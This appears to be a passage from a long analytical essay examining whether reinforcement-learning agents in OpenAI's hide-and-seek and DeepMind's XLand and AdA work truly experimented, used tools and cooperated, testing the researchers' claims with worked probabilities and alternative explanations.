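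To tell whether the agent aims or just keeps throwing until a slab lands in the right place, the researchers would need to compare its success rate per throw with that of a scripted player that throws the same objects equally often in random directions. If the agent's slabs land against the ledge 15% of the time and the scripted player's only 3%, the agent is aiming. If the two rates are equal, the agent's throws are no better than chance, even if it often gets onto the ledge eventually.

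Freezing needs a separate test that compares how often the agent freezes a slab leaning against the ledge with how often it freezes one lying flat on the floor. Rates of 80% and 10% would be strong evidence that it freezes slabs because of what they make possible. Equal rates would suggest a habit that happened to help. The researchers could also lean a slab against the ledge themselves and move the pyramid down to the agent's own floor. If the agent freezes slabs in order to climb, it should then mostly leave the slab alone.

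Neither Stooke and colleagues' paper nor DeepMind's announcement gives these rates. Both chart the agent's scores on six probe tasks, including its tool-use score at three points in training, but a score depends on both how often and how quickly the agent succeeds. An average of 200 points could come from an agent that reaches the pyramid in a quarter of episodes with 800 steps left, or from one that always reaches it with 200 steps left. The team could have run enough episodes to tell these cases apart, since it ran 1,000 for every pairing of 13 saved copies of the agent when testing how agents treat one another.

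## Did the XLand agents experiment, or shuffle objects until the goal was met?

The XLand agent that threw objects about at the foot of a ledge behaved similarly in another probe task, a puzzle with three cubes. It rearranged the cubes for about 40 seconds, met its goal, and then left them alone. Stooke and colleagues call this experimentation, but at least two simpler kinds of behaviour would look much the same on video.

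### Three explanations for one video

One possibility is that the agent disturbs objects at random, out of habit, and would carry on whether or not its goal was satisfied. A more capable agent might search without a plan, trying arrangements until it recognises one that works, and then stop. An agent that tests hypotheses also learns from the arrangements that don't work, so each failure affects what it tries next.

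Suppose that three cubes have to stand in a row with the right one in the middle, and that the agent can't know in advance which one is right. An agent that picks the middle cube at random has a one in three chance on every attempt. An agent that remembers its failures never tries the same cube twice, so it is equally likely to succeed on its first, second or third attempt. The average numbers of attempts are:

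blind retrying: 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3

remembering failures: (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2

An agent that moves objects at random won't stop at the right arrangement, because it is as likely to break up that arrangement as a wrong one. If all three arrangements are equally common, it earns reward about a third of the time.

Even a very short memory provides most of the reduction in attempts. An agent that avoids only the cube that just failed needs 2⅓ attempts on average. To do that well, it only has to see that the present arrangement is wrong and change it, without remembering any earlier attempts.

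A single success within three attempts could come from either blind retrying or a perfect memory. An agent that succeeds on the fourth attempt or later must have repeated a failure. A blind retrier would get that far in about 30% of episodes (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) and would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten episodes. Counting the attempts in even a small set of episodes would therefore help distinguish the two.

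### Fifty seconds with three cubes

The puzzle takes place in a big open room with almost nothing in reach except a black, a purple and a yellow cube. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is a rough line with the purple cube in the middle.

Stooke and colleagues point out that this is much harder physically than logically. Each of the three relations can be true or false, so there are eight combinations, one of which earns reward. But most ways of placing three cubes in a large room leave them far apart. If a room were ten metres square (an invented size) and "near" meant within one metre, black and yellow cubes placed at random would both land near the purple one about once in 1,000 times. They also have to be more than a metre from each other, which lowers the odds to about one in 2,500.

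The agent began by bringing the cubes together rather than scattering them at random. About 10 seconds in, it looked at the result, in which the black and yellow cubes were too close to each other. It reshuffled the cubes several times over the next few dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds, it came upon an arrangement that met the goal, looked at it, and stopped shuffling.

Gathering the cubes makes the problem far easier. If an agent puts the black and yellow cubes down at random spots within a metre of the purple one, those two will be more than a metre apart about 41% of the time, so random reshuffling should succeed after two or three tries on average. Gathering is also an ordinary skill in XLand, where many goals require one object to be near another.

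The episode is therefore strong evidence against random disturbance. A purely random agent would be unlikely to collect the cubes in one place, and it would have no reason to stop when it did. One stop could still be a coincidence, though, and Stooke and colleagues describe only one episode. The agent may have been testing hypotheses or just searching until it succeeded. To distinguish between these, we would need to know which arrangements it tried and whether its later attempts avoided earlier mistakes.

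The puzzle isn't well suited to showing hypothesis testing because it has no hidden information for an experiment to reveal. The goal implies that the purple cube belongs in the middle, and a person who understood it would put the cube there at once. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent plays with the objects as a "fallback" when it can't work out the answer, and checks by eye whether it has succeeded. This is a modest claim, since it describes only a search that stops on success. The agent also searched this way only with objects, and didn't try things out on a co-player when a task called for it.

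### How could the agent know that it had succeeded?

To stop at the right moment, the agent has to recognise success without ever observing its reward, and training could have taught it to do so. It earned a point for every step on which its goal was satisfied, so if it knocked a finished arrangement apart, it lost a point for each step until it had repaired the damage. If the repair took 40 seconds, it lost 300 points. Training therefore favoured leaving objects alone whenever the agent could tell from the images and the goal that it had succeeded, even if self reward-play also encouraged some of the shuffling.

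Stooke and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition inside the network. They ran the agent for 30,000 episodes on held-out test tasks and recorded the activations (the numbers that pass through the network) at the outputs of the memory, the goal encoder, and the goal-attention module, which compares options. They fitted a self-organising map, also called a Kohonen network, to each set of activations.

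A self-organising map is a sheet of units, each holding a list of numbers as long as the activations it represents. For each recorded activation, the fitting procedure finds the unit with the most similar numbers, then shifts the numbers of that unit and its neighbours slightly towards the activation. Eventually, similar activations end up in the same part of the map. The procedure receives no information about what was happening in the game, so it can't simply learn to pick out rewarding states.

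The researchers then labelled each unit with the share of its states in which some property was true, such as whether the agent was currently earning reward. If the property is true for most of the states in some regions of the map and few in others, the map can be used to guess it. They scored these guesses by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share correct when the property is true + share correct when it is false)

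Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If the agent earns reward in 10% of states, a classifier that always predicts "no reward" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. Stooke and colleagues counted a property as present in a module if the classifier's balanced accuracy reached 0.8.

Being in a rewarding state passed this test. So did a stricter version, which also required the network to be right about the relations that made the state rewarding. (The network has an output that predicts whether each relation in its goal currently holds, so the designers had provided some of the machinery for recognising success.)

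The memory's output showed whether it was early in the episode and whether the agent was holding something. The goal module's output showed neither, but it did distinguish goals that were one relation away from success from goals that were several away. None of the three modules passed the test for the state of every relation in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent has a good but narrow grasp of its situation, limited mostly to what matters for its current option.

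A score of 0.8 falls short of reliable recognition. Suppose the map correctly identifies 85% of rewarding states and 80% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.825. If 100 states in 1,000 are rewarding, it will flag 85 of them and 180 of the other 900, so about two-thirds of the flagged states will be false alarms. The agent may do better, since it uses the full activations, which the map only crudely summarizes.

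The analysis also doesn't show that the agent uses this information to decide when to stop. To test this, the researchers would have had to alter the activations and see whether the agent resumed shuffling. In the cube puzzle, the internal signs of success were weak. An agent that was sure of keeping its goal satisfied should have predicted a return close to 100, but the value estimate stayed low after the cubes were in place, and Stooke and colleagues describe the agent as still "clearly not content". The agent stopped anyway. The part of the network that chooses actions may have recognised the solution better than the part that predicts reward, or it may have stopped for some other reason.

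### AdA, an agent trained on repeated attempts

DeepMind returned to the question in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a new version of XLand and a new agent called AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA's tasks contain facts that it can discover only by trying things.

These facts are production rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple pyramid when the two come near each other. The game can hide all or part of a rule from the player. Many tasks require an object that doesn't exist at the start, so the player has to find out which objects to combine. Training tasks also include dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only useless ones, so an agent that triggers every rule it can find may make the task impossible to solve.

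AdA plays each task several times in a row. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world returns to its starting state. The agent's memory carries over between trials and resets only when the task changes. During training, AdA had one to six trials per task. Unlike the 2021 agent, it also observes the reward from its previous step, so it doesn't have to judge its success from images alone.

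This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which training shapes how an agent learns from its own recent experience. The network's parameters don't change during a test, so any improvement from one trial to the next must come from memory. Training counts the reward from all the trials, so a discovery in the first trial also adds to the reward from each later one.

AdA's training therefore selected for experimentation. The behavior is still emergent in the sense used here, because the agent got no reward specifically for experimenting, but the designers built a world full of hidden rules, let the agent try again with its memory intact, and rewarded it for doing better. Bauer and colleagues note that this kind of training is known to be able to produce agents that experiment to reduce their uncertainty. The 2021 agent had one continuous attempt at each task and few hidden facts to discover, so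 AdA's results can't show that the earlier agent also tested hypotheses.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks, with up to 13 trials on each. They scored only the last trial, comparing its reward with that of a version of AdA trained on the test tasks. AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, and the biggest gain came from the second trial.

AdA's developers also wrote 30 probe tasks by hand and recruited 100 people to play them. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of XLand. Because people remember tasks they have already played, each player attempted each task only once, with a fixed number of trials between one and eight. That left about 19 people for each combination of task and number of trials. The median score rose with extra trials for both the people and AdA, at least as steeply for AdA. The comparison of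 absolute scores is less reliable, because players reported lag and some tasks needed very precise control.

In one task, the player had to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one would destroy it. People could solve this by pushing the objects with a third one. AdA couldn't, and Bauer and colleagues attribute this to such situations being extremely rare in its training. AdA did solve a task that people failed, which required combining eight objects on a small plateau without knocking any off.

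### What "hypothesis-driven" means

Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's exploration as hypothesis-driven. Their main example is a probe task called Wrong Pair Disappears, in which the player has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With only one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and either makes the cube or destroys the objects it needs. With more trials, it goes to the right objects sooner and combines them correctly. After eight, it scores almost as well as the version that had trained on the task.

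Experimentation usually means more than trying various combinations. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, a review of how people reason about cause and effect, define hypothesis-driven exploration as forming possible explanations and then choosing the actions most likely to tell them apart. They cite an experiment in which preschool children played more with a toy when they were less certain how it worked. By their definition, an agent would have to choose its next combination because of what the result would reveal.

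Better scores in later trials don't settle the matter, because an agent can improve just by repeating whatever worked. Another of the 30 tasks comes close to the example of the three cubes. The world contains three spheres, and picking up one of them creates the object that the player needs. There is time to reach only one sphere per trial, so the best anyone can do at first is guess. Different kinds of memory lead to different success rates:

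| What the agent remembers | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Successes only | 33% | 56% | 70% | 87% |
| Successes and failures | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The third trial would best distinguish the two explanations. By then, an agent that learns from failure should always succeed, while an agent that only repeats its successes should still fail 30% of the time. Bauer and colleagues measure total reward in the last trial, which depends on the agent's speed as well as how often it picks the right sphere. Counting the agent's choices would separate the explanations more clearly.

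Two other results suggest that AdA does more than repeat its successes. In the first, the researchers let an expert agent control AdA's body for one trial while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then triggered the correct rule immediately in a task where it would normally have tried different objects to find it. If AdA had only been shuffling objects out of habit, it should have continued after the demonstration. Its exploration evidently depends on what it already knows, much as the children's play did. In tasks with three or more rules, however, AdA tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring.

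The second result comes from a version of AdA that Bauer and colleagues trained on up to 24 trials per task, with a memory lengthened to match. It kept improving over episodes of more than 30 minutes. The researchers conclude that AdA draws on knowledge from many trials and doesn't just react to the latest one. An agent that avoided only its last mistake, like the one that needs 2⅓ attempts with the cubes, would gain little from such a long memory.

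There is less evidence that AdA seeks information for its own sake. An agent might have to choose between a safe option that gives 40 points per trial and an unknown one that has a 30% chance of giving 100 points in every trial and a 70% chance of always giving nothing. With one trial, the safe option is better, at 40 points against an average of 30. With eight trials, it is better to try the unknown option first and switch to the safe one if it fails, which scores 436 points on average, compared with 320 for always choosing the safe one. An agent that plans ahead in this way should be willing to score less in its first trial when it knows that seven more will follow.

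AdA is told how many trials remain, but its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. Its tasks may rarely offer this kind of choice. With the three spheres, for example, the best first move is the same however many trials follow. Bauer and colleagues also suggest that their training may have discouraged the behaviour, because it counted reward from every trial and discounted later rewards.

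### Learning from failure without planning to

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested what an agent needs to explore when its training offers no bonus for exploring. They trained a language model to choose between three slot machines with different, unknown odds, which stayed the same for a while and then changed. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a player who knows the best machine scores 1.

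The agent scored 0.70 when the odds lasted for 30 rounds on average, but only 0.04, within the margin of error of random play, when they lasted for one. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads its history) to 32 had a similar effect. In a grid maze where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes, its score also dropped from 0.67 to about zero when the maze didn't repeat or its memory was too short. The 2021 XLand agent also had a memory, and its world stayed the same for two minutes, so something it learned early in an episode could still be useful later.

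The researchers also stopped giving credit for reward in later rounds, expecting exploration to disappear. This made no appreciable difference with the slot machines, but in the maze it reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41. To explain the slot machine result, they tentatively suggest that the network's estimates vary almost at random while it has little evidence and settle down as it gains more. This would resemble Thompson sampling, a method that picks each option with roughly the probability that it is the best one.

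If they are right, an agent can learn from its failures without ever choosing an action for the information it will provide. It tries whatever looks promising, and each failure makes that option look less promising. AdA might work this way, which would explain why it used earlier trials and why it didn't explore more when it had more trials ahead.

Similar training has made language models explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared ordinary training on single episodes with training across several episodes in the puzzle game Minesweeper. The model trained across episodes tried a wider variety of moves and performed better.

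### Counting attempts and checking experiments

Recent tests are designed to stop agents from succeeding by brute force. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. Its developers ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure that it couldn't beat any level after the introductory one. They also score agents by how many actions they need compared with people, so blind retrying lowers the score even when it eventually works. Similar checks on the cube puzzle would show whether the agent did better than random play or blind reshuffling, but not whether it had learned from its failures. It could also need fewer attempts because it had worked out from the goal that the purple cube belongs in the middle.

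Agents can also succeed at a task despite experimenting poorly. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents look at scenes that do or don't follow a hidden rule, then build their own scenes to test their guesses. Across 22 games, the agents failed to design informative experiments, and their accuracy in labelling scenes was a poor guide to whether they had found the rule.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded what kinds of experiments agents ran as well as whether they succeeded. They gave 13 language models a set of variables with meaningless names and asked which ones directly affected an outcome. The models had a limited budget for collecting data and running experiments. A controlled experiment tests for a direct effect by changing one variable, A, while holding the others fixed. Changing A without holding the others fixed isn't enough, because A may affect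 the outcome only through another variable, B.

When the researchers made the budget 125 times larger, the share of completely correct answers rose from 17% to 78%. But the agent tested more variables without testing them any better. It ran no controlled experiments at any budget below the largest, and at the largest it ran one in only 15% of episodes. Interpreting evidence was a smaller problem. A model found the right answer in 14 of 15 cases when given results from controlled experiments, and in 9 of 15 when given results from uncontrolled ones. Across the whole study, 94.5% of the errors that the researchers could trace came from how the models gathered evidence.

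Three models ran controlled experiments without being told to. GPT-6 Astra found the right answer every time, and the other two found it 60% and 53% of the time. Three more models began to run controlled experiments once the researchers gave them a written five-step procedure, and they then reached 87%, 73% and 40%.

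## Did the agents learn to cooperate?

Researchers reported cooperation in both hide-and-seek and XLand, but the term means something different in each. In hide-and-seek, all the hiders receive the same reward, so each one gains when the team does well. In XLand, each player has its own goal, which other players may share, ignore or oppose.

### Hiders on the same team

Baker and colleagues found that hiders learned to divide up their work, often bringing a separate box each when they built a shelter. When the hiders were defending against box surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

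These percentages are weaker evidence of coordination than they may seem. Suppose that a lone hider locks 72% of the boxes (an invented figure), and that hiders in a team ignore one another, so that each has a 72% chance of locking any given box. The share of boxes that at least one of them locks is:

two hiders: 1 − 0.28² = 92%, or 28% more than a lone hider

three hiders: 1 − 0.28³ = 98%, or 36% more

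Hiders that ignored each other could therefore come close to the reported figures. Perfectly coordinated hiders couldn't do much better, because locking every box would mean locking only 39% more than the lone hider did.

One episode that Baker and colleagues traced is harder to explain as the agents working separately. In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner, one hider pulled the ramp into the room while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. The hiders then blocked the doors. In another variant, three hiders worked together to trap the seekers. The hiders couldn't send messages, so any coordination had to come from seeing what the others were doing, or from habits that fitted together because the same network controlled them all.

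Teamwork is less surprising than tool use here because teammates share the reward. If a hider fetches a box that delays the seekers, every hider gains, including the one that fetched it. The reward doesn't penalize moving boxes, so a hider can't gain by leaving the work to others. Teamwork also wasn't necessary for the main strategies, since all six stages appeared when Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker.

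### Thirteen checkpoints

To see how XLand agents treat players with different goals, Stooke and colleagues used 13 checkpoints from the fifth and last generation, saved 10 billion training steps apart. They paired every checkpoint with every other one and with a copy of itself. Because it can matter which checkpoint plays which role, they counted swapped roles as a separate pairing, for a total of 169 (13 × 13). Each pairing played 1,000 episodes of each of three games.

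With that many episodes, the margin of error for any one pairing is at most about three percentage points. But all 13 checkpoints come from one generation's training, and a second training run might have developed differently. The checkpoints had trained only against agents from earlier generations, never against one another.

One of the games was a two-player form of hide-and-seek, which leaves no room for cooperation. Later checkpoints were better at both hiding and seeking. The researchers also calculated the Nash equilibrium, a mix of checkpoints for each role such that neither side could do better by changing only its own mix. At first, newer checkpoints kept replacing older ones as hiders in the equilibrium, while the earliest checkpoint remained the seeker. Then the seekers improved while the hiders did not, and the role that was improving switched several times. Stooke and colleagues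 suggest that the agent learned these skills in other games, including ones where its goal was to see another player who was busy with something else.

Later checkpoints are therefore better players in general, which makes the results of the other two games harder to interpret. A change in how an agent treats its co-player could be a side effect of getting better at reaching its own goals.

### Choosing the other sphere

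The conflict-avoidance game has a purple sphere and a yellow sphere. The first player earns reward when either sphere is on the orange floor. The second player earns reward only when the yellow sphere is on the grey floor. If the first player takes the purple sphere, both can earn reward, but if it takes the yellow one, they have to compete for it.

All the episodes took place in one world, where the players started equally far from both spheres and could see the target floors. This setup was meant to rule out the agent just going for the nearer sphere.

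When the agent played against a copy of itself, it increasingly avoided conflict as training went on, while its score stayed about the same. The earliest checkpoints didn't avoid conflict, and they earned less the more experienced their co-players were.

Avoidance can help an agent even when its score stays flat. Suppose an uncontested sphere is worth 600 points, and a contested one is worth 600 against a clumsy co-player but only 300 against a skilled one. As its co-players improve, an agent that picks spheres at random will drop from 600 points to 450, while an agent that always takes the uncontested purple sphere will stay at 600. Avoidance may have protected the agent from a loss that the early checkpoints suffered. In that case it was also in the agent's own interest, and the agent gave up nothing, because the purple sphere satisfied its goal just as well.

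The agent may instead have come to prefer purple spheres, or spheres on one side of the room. Because the second player always wanted the yellow sphere, either preference would have looked like avoiding conflict. A thousand episodes in the same world can't rule this out. The researchers could have tested it by making the second player want the purple sphere. An agent that avoids conflict should then switch to yellow, while one with a fixed preference should keep taking purple.

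### The Chicken game

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each does best by driving straight on while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. Stooke and colleagues built an XLand version with these payoffs, the agent's first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
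| Agent defects | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A cooperator gets 1 whatever the other player does. This differs from the usual version of Chicken, in which swerving alone is worse than swerving together. If the co-player cooperates with probability p, the agent's average payoffs are:

cooperating: 1 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1

defecting: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defecting is better only if the co-player cooperates more than half the time. If both players cooperate half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is the game's mixed equilibrium. The game also has two equilibria in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects.

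An agent that cares only about its own payoff may have good reason to cooperate. If it expects its co-player to defect 60% of the time, defecting earns it 0.8 on average, while cooperating guarantees it 1. Because cooperation is the safe option here, an agent that chooses it more often does not necessarily have any tendency to help the other player.

Nor is mutual cooperation the best result for the pair. It yields 2 points in total, while one cooperator and one defector get 3 between them. If two copies of an agent choose independently and each cooperates with probability c, each gets on average

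c × 1 + (1 − c) × 2c = 3c − 2c²

Each player's payoff is highest, at 1.125, when both cooperate 75% of the time (c = 0.75). If they cooperate more often, both do worse, and at 100% each gets 1, the same as in the mixed equilibrium.

### What the payoffs stand for

The 2 in the table is the number of options in the player's goal that count as successful defection. It isn't an amount of reward, because XLand never gives a player more than 1 per step. The goal has only one cooperative option, but satisfying any of the three earns the same reward.

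Having two ways to defect helps an agent only if it can pick the quicker one. If every option took equally long to satisfy, defecting would earn as much as cooperating when the co-player cooperated, and nothing when both defected.

Suppose that each option takes 0 to 600 steps to satisfy, with all times equally likely, and then stays satisfied. In a 900-step episode, a single option takes 300 steps on average, leaving 600 rewarded steps, while the quicker of two options takes 200 on average, leaving 700. Defecting would then be worthwhile only if the co-player cooperated more than 86% of the time (600 ÷ 700), rather than 50%. With these invented numbers, selfish agents could cooperate in most episodes.

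To cooperate, the agent needs its co-player to see the yellow pyramid, and there must be a clear line between the yellow cube and the yellow sphere but not between the black and purple pyramids. To defect, the agent must see the yellow pyramid while its co-player doesn't, and there must be a clear line between either the black cube and black sphere or the purple cube and purple sphere. Two players can't both defect successfully, since each would have to see the pyramid while the other didn't.

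Stooke and colleagues used three relations of the same type in each option so that the options would be similarly hard to satisfy. They ran the game in 1,000 different worlds, which should even out lucky object placements. But the options would still differ in every world. For example, cooperating requires something to block the line between two pyramids, while defecting requires the co-player to look elsewhere. If an agent got better at arranging the objects for one option than for the other, its rate of cooperation would change even if its attitude to the co-player stayed the same.

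The wording of the goals also makes mutual cooperation harder than it appears from the table. A defector looks at the yellow pyramid for its own benefit, and this helps a cooperating co-player. When both players cooperate, each needs the other to look at the pyramid, but neither gains anything from looking at it.

### Copies and beginners

Stooke and colleagues found that in Chicken, an agent cooperated more often with a copy of itself as training went on, but tended to defect more against a very early checkpoint. Their explanation is that cooperation requires two capable players, so it is harder with a weak partner and becomes the preferred solution between equals.

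Given these goals, the agent might do this without judging its partner's ability. An early checkpoint that wanders may rarely see the yellow pyramid, which makes the cooperative option hard to satisfy and meets one of the conditions for defecting. A more capable co-player may see the pyramid more often, which has the opposite effect. The agent would only have to pursue whichever option looked achievable, as its goal-attention module encourages.

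Self-interest would produce the same pattern. Skilled co-players interfere with a defector more often than weak ones do, so an agent that has learned to maximize its own reward would defect against beginners and be more cautious with its equals.

The agent had chances to learn cooperation in training, because XLand includes fully cooperative games, in which both players share a goal, such as bringing the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere. From the third generation on, however, the task-selection system increasingly chose competitive games and stronger co-players. Cooperation thus rose in a generation that faced more competition than the early ones. In competitive games, an agent may often do better by pursuing an option that its opponent can't block, which would explain both the purple spheres and the cooperative choices in Chicken.

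The researchers could test these explanations by giving players two cooperative options and only one way to defect. If cooperation then rose sharply, the number of options would explain much of the behaviour. They could also use scripted co-players, one that always looks at the yellow pyramid and one that never does. Measuring the reward each choice earned would show whether the game was a dilemma for these agents. For Chicken, the researchers charted how often agents cooperated but not the agents' scores, which they did chart for the game with the spheres.

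### Leading a follower

Another probe task required the agent to influence its co-player. The agent earned reward when the co-player stood on a particular floor. The co-player had a fixed policy of following the agent, so the agent only had to walk to that floor and let the co-player join it.

The agent never earned any reward in this task, or in a harder version with a smaller and higher target floor. It also failed at Sheep Herder, in which it had to get the other player to stand near certain objects. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked the theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others want or will do) needed to steer another player. The agent couldn't see the follower's goal, so it would have had to infer it by moving around and watching how the follower reacted.

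The agent also had little opportunity to learn this in training. Some of the automatically generated test tasks required the agent to get another player onto a chosen floor. The researchers found these tasks impossible even for people, because the other player had no reason to go there. The training filter rejects tasks in which the agent never scores, so it would have rejected similar ones. The agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about how to pursue such goals.

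After 100 million further steps of training on the easier version, the agent earned reward consistently. That is less than 0.1% of the training between the first and last checkpoints, but it amounts to about 111,000 episodes, or five months of play at normal speed. The agent could have improved without acquiring a theory of mind. With the same follower in every episode, it could succeed by learning to go to the target floor and stay there. To test whether it understood the follower, the researchers would have to change how the other player behaved, for example by having it run away from the agent. An agent that had learned to predict the other player might then drive it towards the target floor from behind.

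This failure limits what we can conclude about cooperation from the Chicken results. An agent can choose a cooperative option without knowing what its co-player is trying to do. In the follower task, the two players' goals were compatible, but the agent still failed because it had to use the other player's behaviour to reach its own goal.

### Two players with the same goal

DeepMind later trained a version of AdA, the XLand agent that improves over repeated attempts, to work with a partner. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, half of its training tasks had two players, who always shared a goal. Its partners were earlier snapshots of itself and a policy that acted at random. A rule of the game could be visible to one player and hidden from the other.

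Bauer and colleagues compared two copies of AdA with one copy and a random partner on 216 held-out tasks that a single player could solve. The two copies did much better, both on their first attempt and after several. The researchers take this as a sign that the copies were dividing the work.

As with the hiders, two capable players can do better than one without coordinating. If one copy solves a task half the time, two copies working independently will solve it 75% of the time, as long as they don't interfere with each other. A partner that acts randomly can also use up objects that AdA needs, so a partner that stood still would have made a fairer comparison.

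A task called Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly provides better evidence, because neither player can solve it alone. An opaque wall separates the players, so each sees only its own half of the world. The players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order, and some of the objects they need can't be moved. Two copies of AdA scored higher with more attempts. In tasks like this one, they first explored, sometimes separately and sometimes together, then settled into a more efficient way of sharing the work.

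These pairs learned to coordinate during the test, without further training, whereas the 2021 agent needed 100 million more training steps to learn to lead a follower. But AdA had trained with partners throughout, and it was always rewarded when its partner succeeded. So it never had to give up reward to help another player, and neither did the hiders.

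## Were these behaviours really unrewarded?

Hiders gain or lose reward as a team, and AdA always shared a goal with its partner, so their teamwork was rewarded. It is less clear whether tool use and experimentation were. Baker and colleagues write that hide-and-seek has "no explicit incentives for agents to interact with objects in the environment", and no direct incentives to explore. OpenAI made the same claim in its announcement. But Baker and colleagues also argue that the agents create an implicit incentive to use tools by competing with one another, so it would overstate their claim to say that nobody rewarded tool use.

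### A bonus for locking and a reason to lock

Baker and colleagues explicitly rewarded locking a box in one of the tests they wrote for their trained agents. The agent has to find the box, lock it and return to its starting point. It gains 5 points for locking the box and loses 5 for unlocking it, whether or not the lock is useful.

A hider that locks a box during the preparation phase receives no reward on that step, but the lock affects its later rewards, which keep most of their value despite the delay. Suppose an unlocked barricade holds for the whole game half the time and otherwise fails halfway through the scored steps. The hider's total reward is 144 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 72. If locking the box makes the barricade hold every time, the average rises to 144. The lock is then worth 72 points, or about 48 after discounting from the start of the episode.

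The training algorithm reinforces locking because it helps earn points, just as it would if a designer had added a bonus for it. This is instrumental reinforcement, so "unrewarded" is too strong a word for locking, fort building or ramp use.

The two kinds of reward still lead to different behaviour. A bonus for locking would reward a hider for locking a box in an empty corner, while hide-and-seek rewards locking only when it helps keep the team out of sight. Baker and colleagues also tried versions of the game with food, which show how closely the hiders' building depends on the reward. In one version, five food pellets lay in the middle of the arena. Hiders could eat only while the whole team was out of sight, and each pellet could give them an extra point per step. They learned to build their forts around the food, although the reward did not directly depend on where the forts were.

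In a second version, each pellet disappeared when a hider reached it, and a new one appeared somewhere else in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth or a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders built a fort around all of it. When the square's sides were a quarter as long as the arena's, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Presumably a fort around this larger square was too hard to finish, or to discover, for the food to be worth the effort.

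Baker and colleagues suspect that their agents needed so many games to learn because the reward is only indirectly related to the behaviour it produces. Only a very specific set of actions increases a hider's or seeker's score, and the agents have to come across those actions before they can be rewarded for them.

The claim that nothing encouraged the agents to explore needs a small correction. The training settings include an entropy coefficient of 0.01, which adds a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy doesn't settle on one action too early. This bonus is part of the training objective, not the game's reward. For a yes-or-no action such as grabbing, it is at most 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007, while the algorithm rescales its advantage estimates to a typical size of about 1. The bonus keeps agents trying things now and then, but it doesn't favour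 grabbing a box over turning left.

### What the designers supplied

Designers can also steer agents without using reward. The hide-and-seek agents were given grab and lock actions, ramps, and elongated boxes suited to building walls. Their input listed each visible box and ramp as a separate item with its own position, so they didn't have to learn from images which parts of the scene were movable objects.

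These choices determine which kinds of tool use are possible. In the simpler version of the game with a single corner room, the agents could lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them instead of locking it at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues also found that agents could need far more training if each had its own lock, instead of one that the whole team could open, or if the minimum number of elongated boxes changed.

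The preparation phase makes building worthwhile without rewarding it directly. Seekers can't interfere and no reward is at stake, so hiders lose nothing by fetching a box instead of running. The discount factor of 0.998 also makes building worthwhile. With XLand's 0.99, a reward 96 steps away would keep 38% of its weight instead of 83%, and a fort that held for the whole game would be worth about 29 points at the start of the episode instead of about 103.

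The penalty for leaving the area doesn't depend on boxes either, but an agent loses 10 points for a single step too far outside, as much as a hider earns in ten steps out of sight. The penalty and the outer walls together ended the hiders' early strategy of running away permanently behind a wall they were holding. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the penalty was a backup in case agents found a way through the outer walls.

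Another experiment shows how much a penalty like this can matter. Baker and colleagues designed a game in which seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. The hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. The designers had added a penalty for hiders that stood near the outer walls, and they varied when it applied:

- With no penalty, the trap appeared after about 35 billion steps of experience.
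- With a penalty after the preparation phase, it took about 70 billion.
- With a penalty throughout the episode, it took about 140 billion, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with an elongated box.

The last group learned a new use for a box because of a rule about where hiders could stand. The designers had not mentioned the trap or the pushing, but their penalty affected both.

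The grab and lock actions and the ramps made the hide-and-seek strategies possible, while the preparation phase, the discount factor and the penalty helped to make them rewarding. This doesn't contradict the claim that there was no explicit incentive to touch objects, but it does mean that the strategies depended on the designers' choices as well as on competition.

### Self reward-play

DeepMind's announcement of the XLand results presents experimentation as a general behaviour that emerged from training on a huge range of games. It describes the network, the selection of tasks and the succession of generations, but it leaves out an objective that helped to train the first two generations. Stooke and colleagues call this objective self reward-play and define its reward as

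self reward = | rₜ − rₜ₋₁ |

Here rₜ is the ordinary XLand reward (1 or 0) at the current step, and rₜ₋₁ is the reward at the previous step. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the agent gets 1 when its goal goes from unmet to met or from met to unmet, and 0 otherwise.

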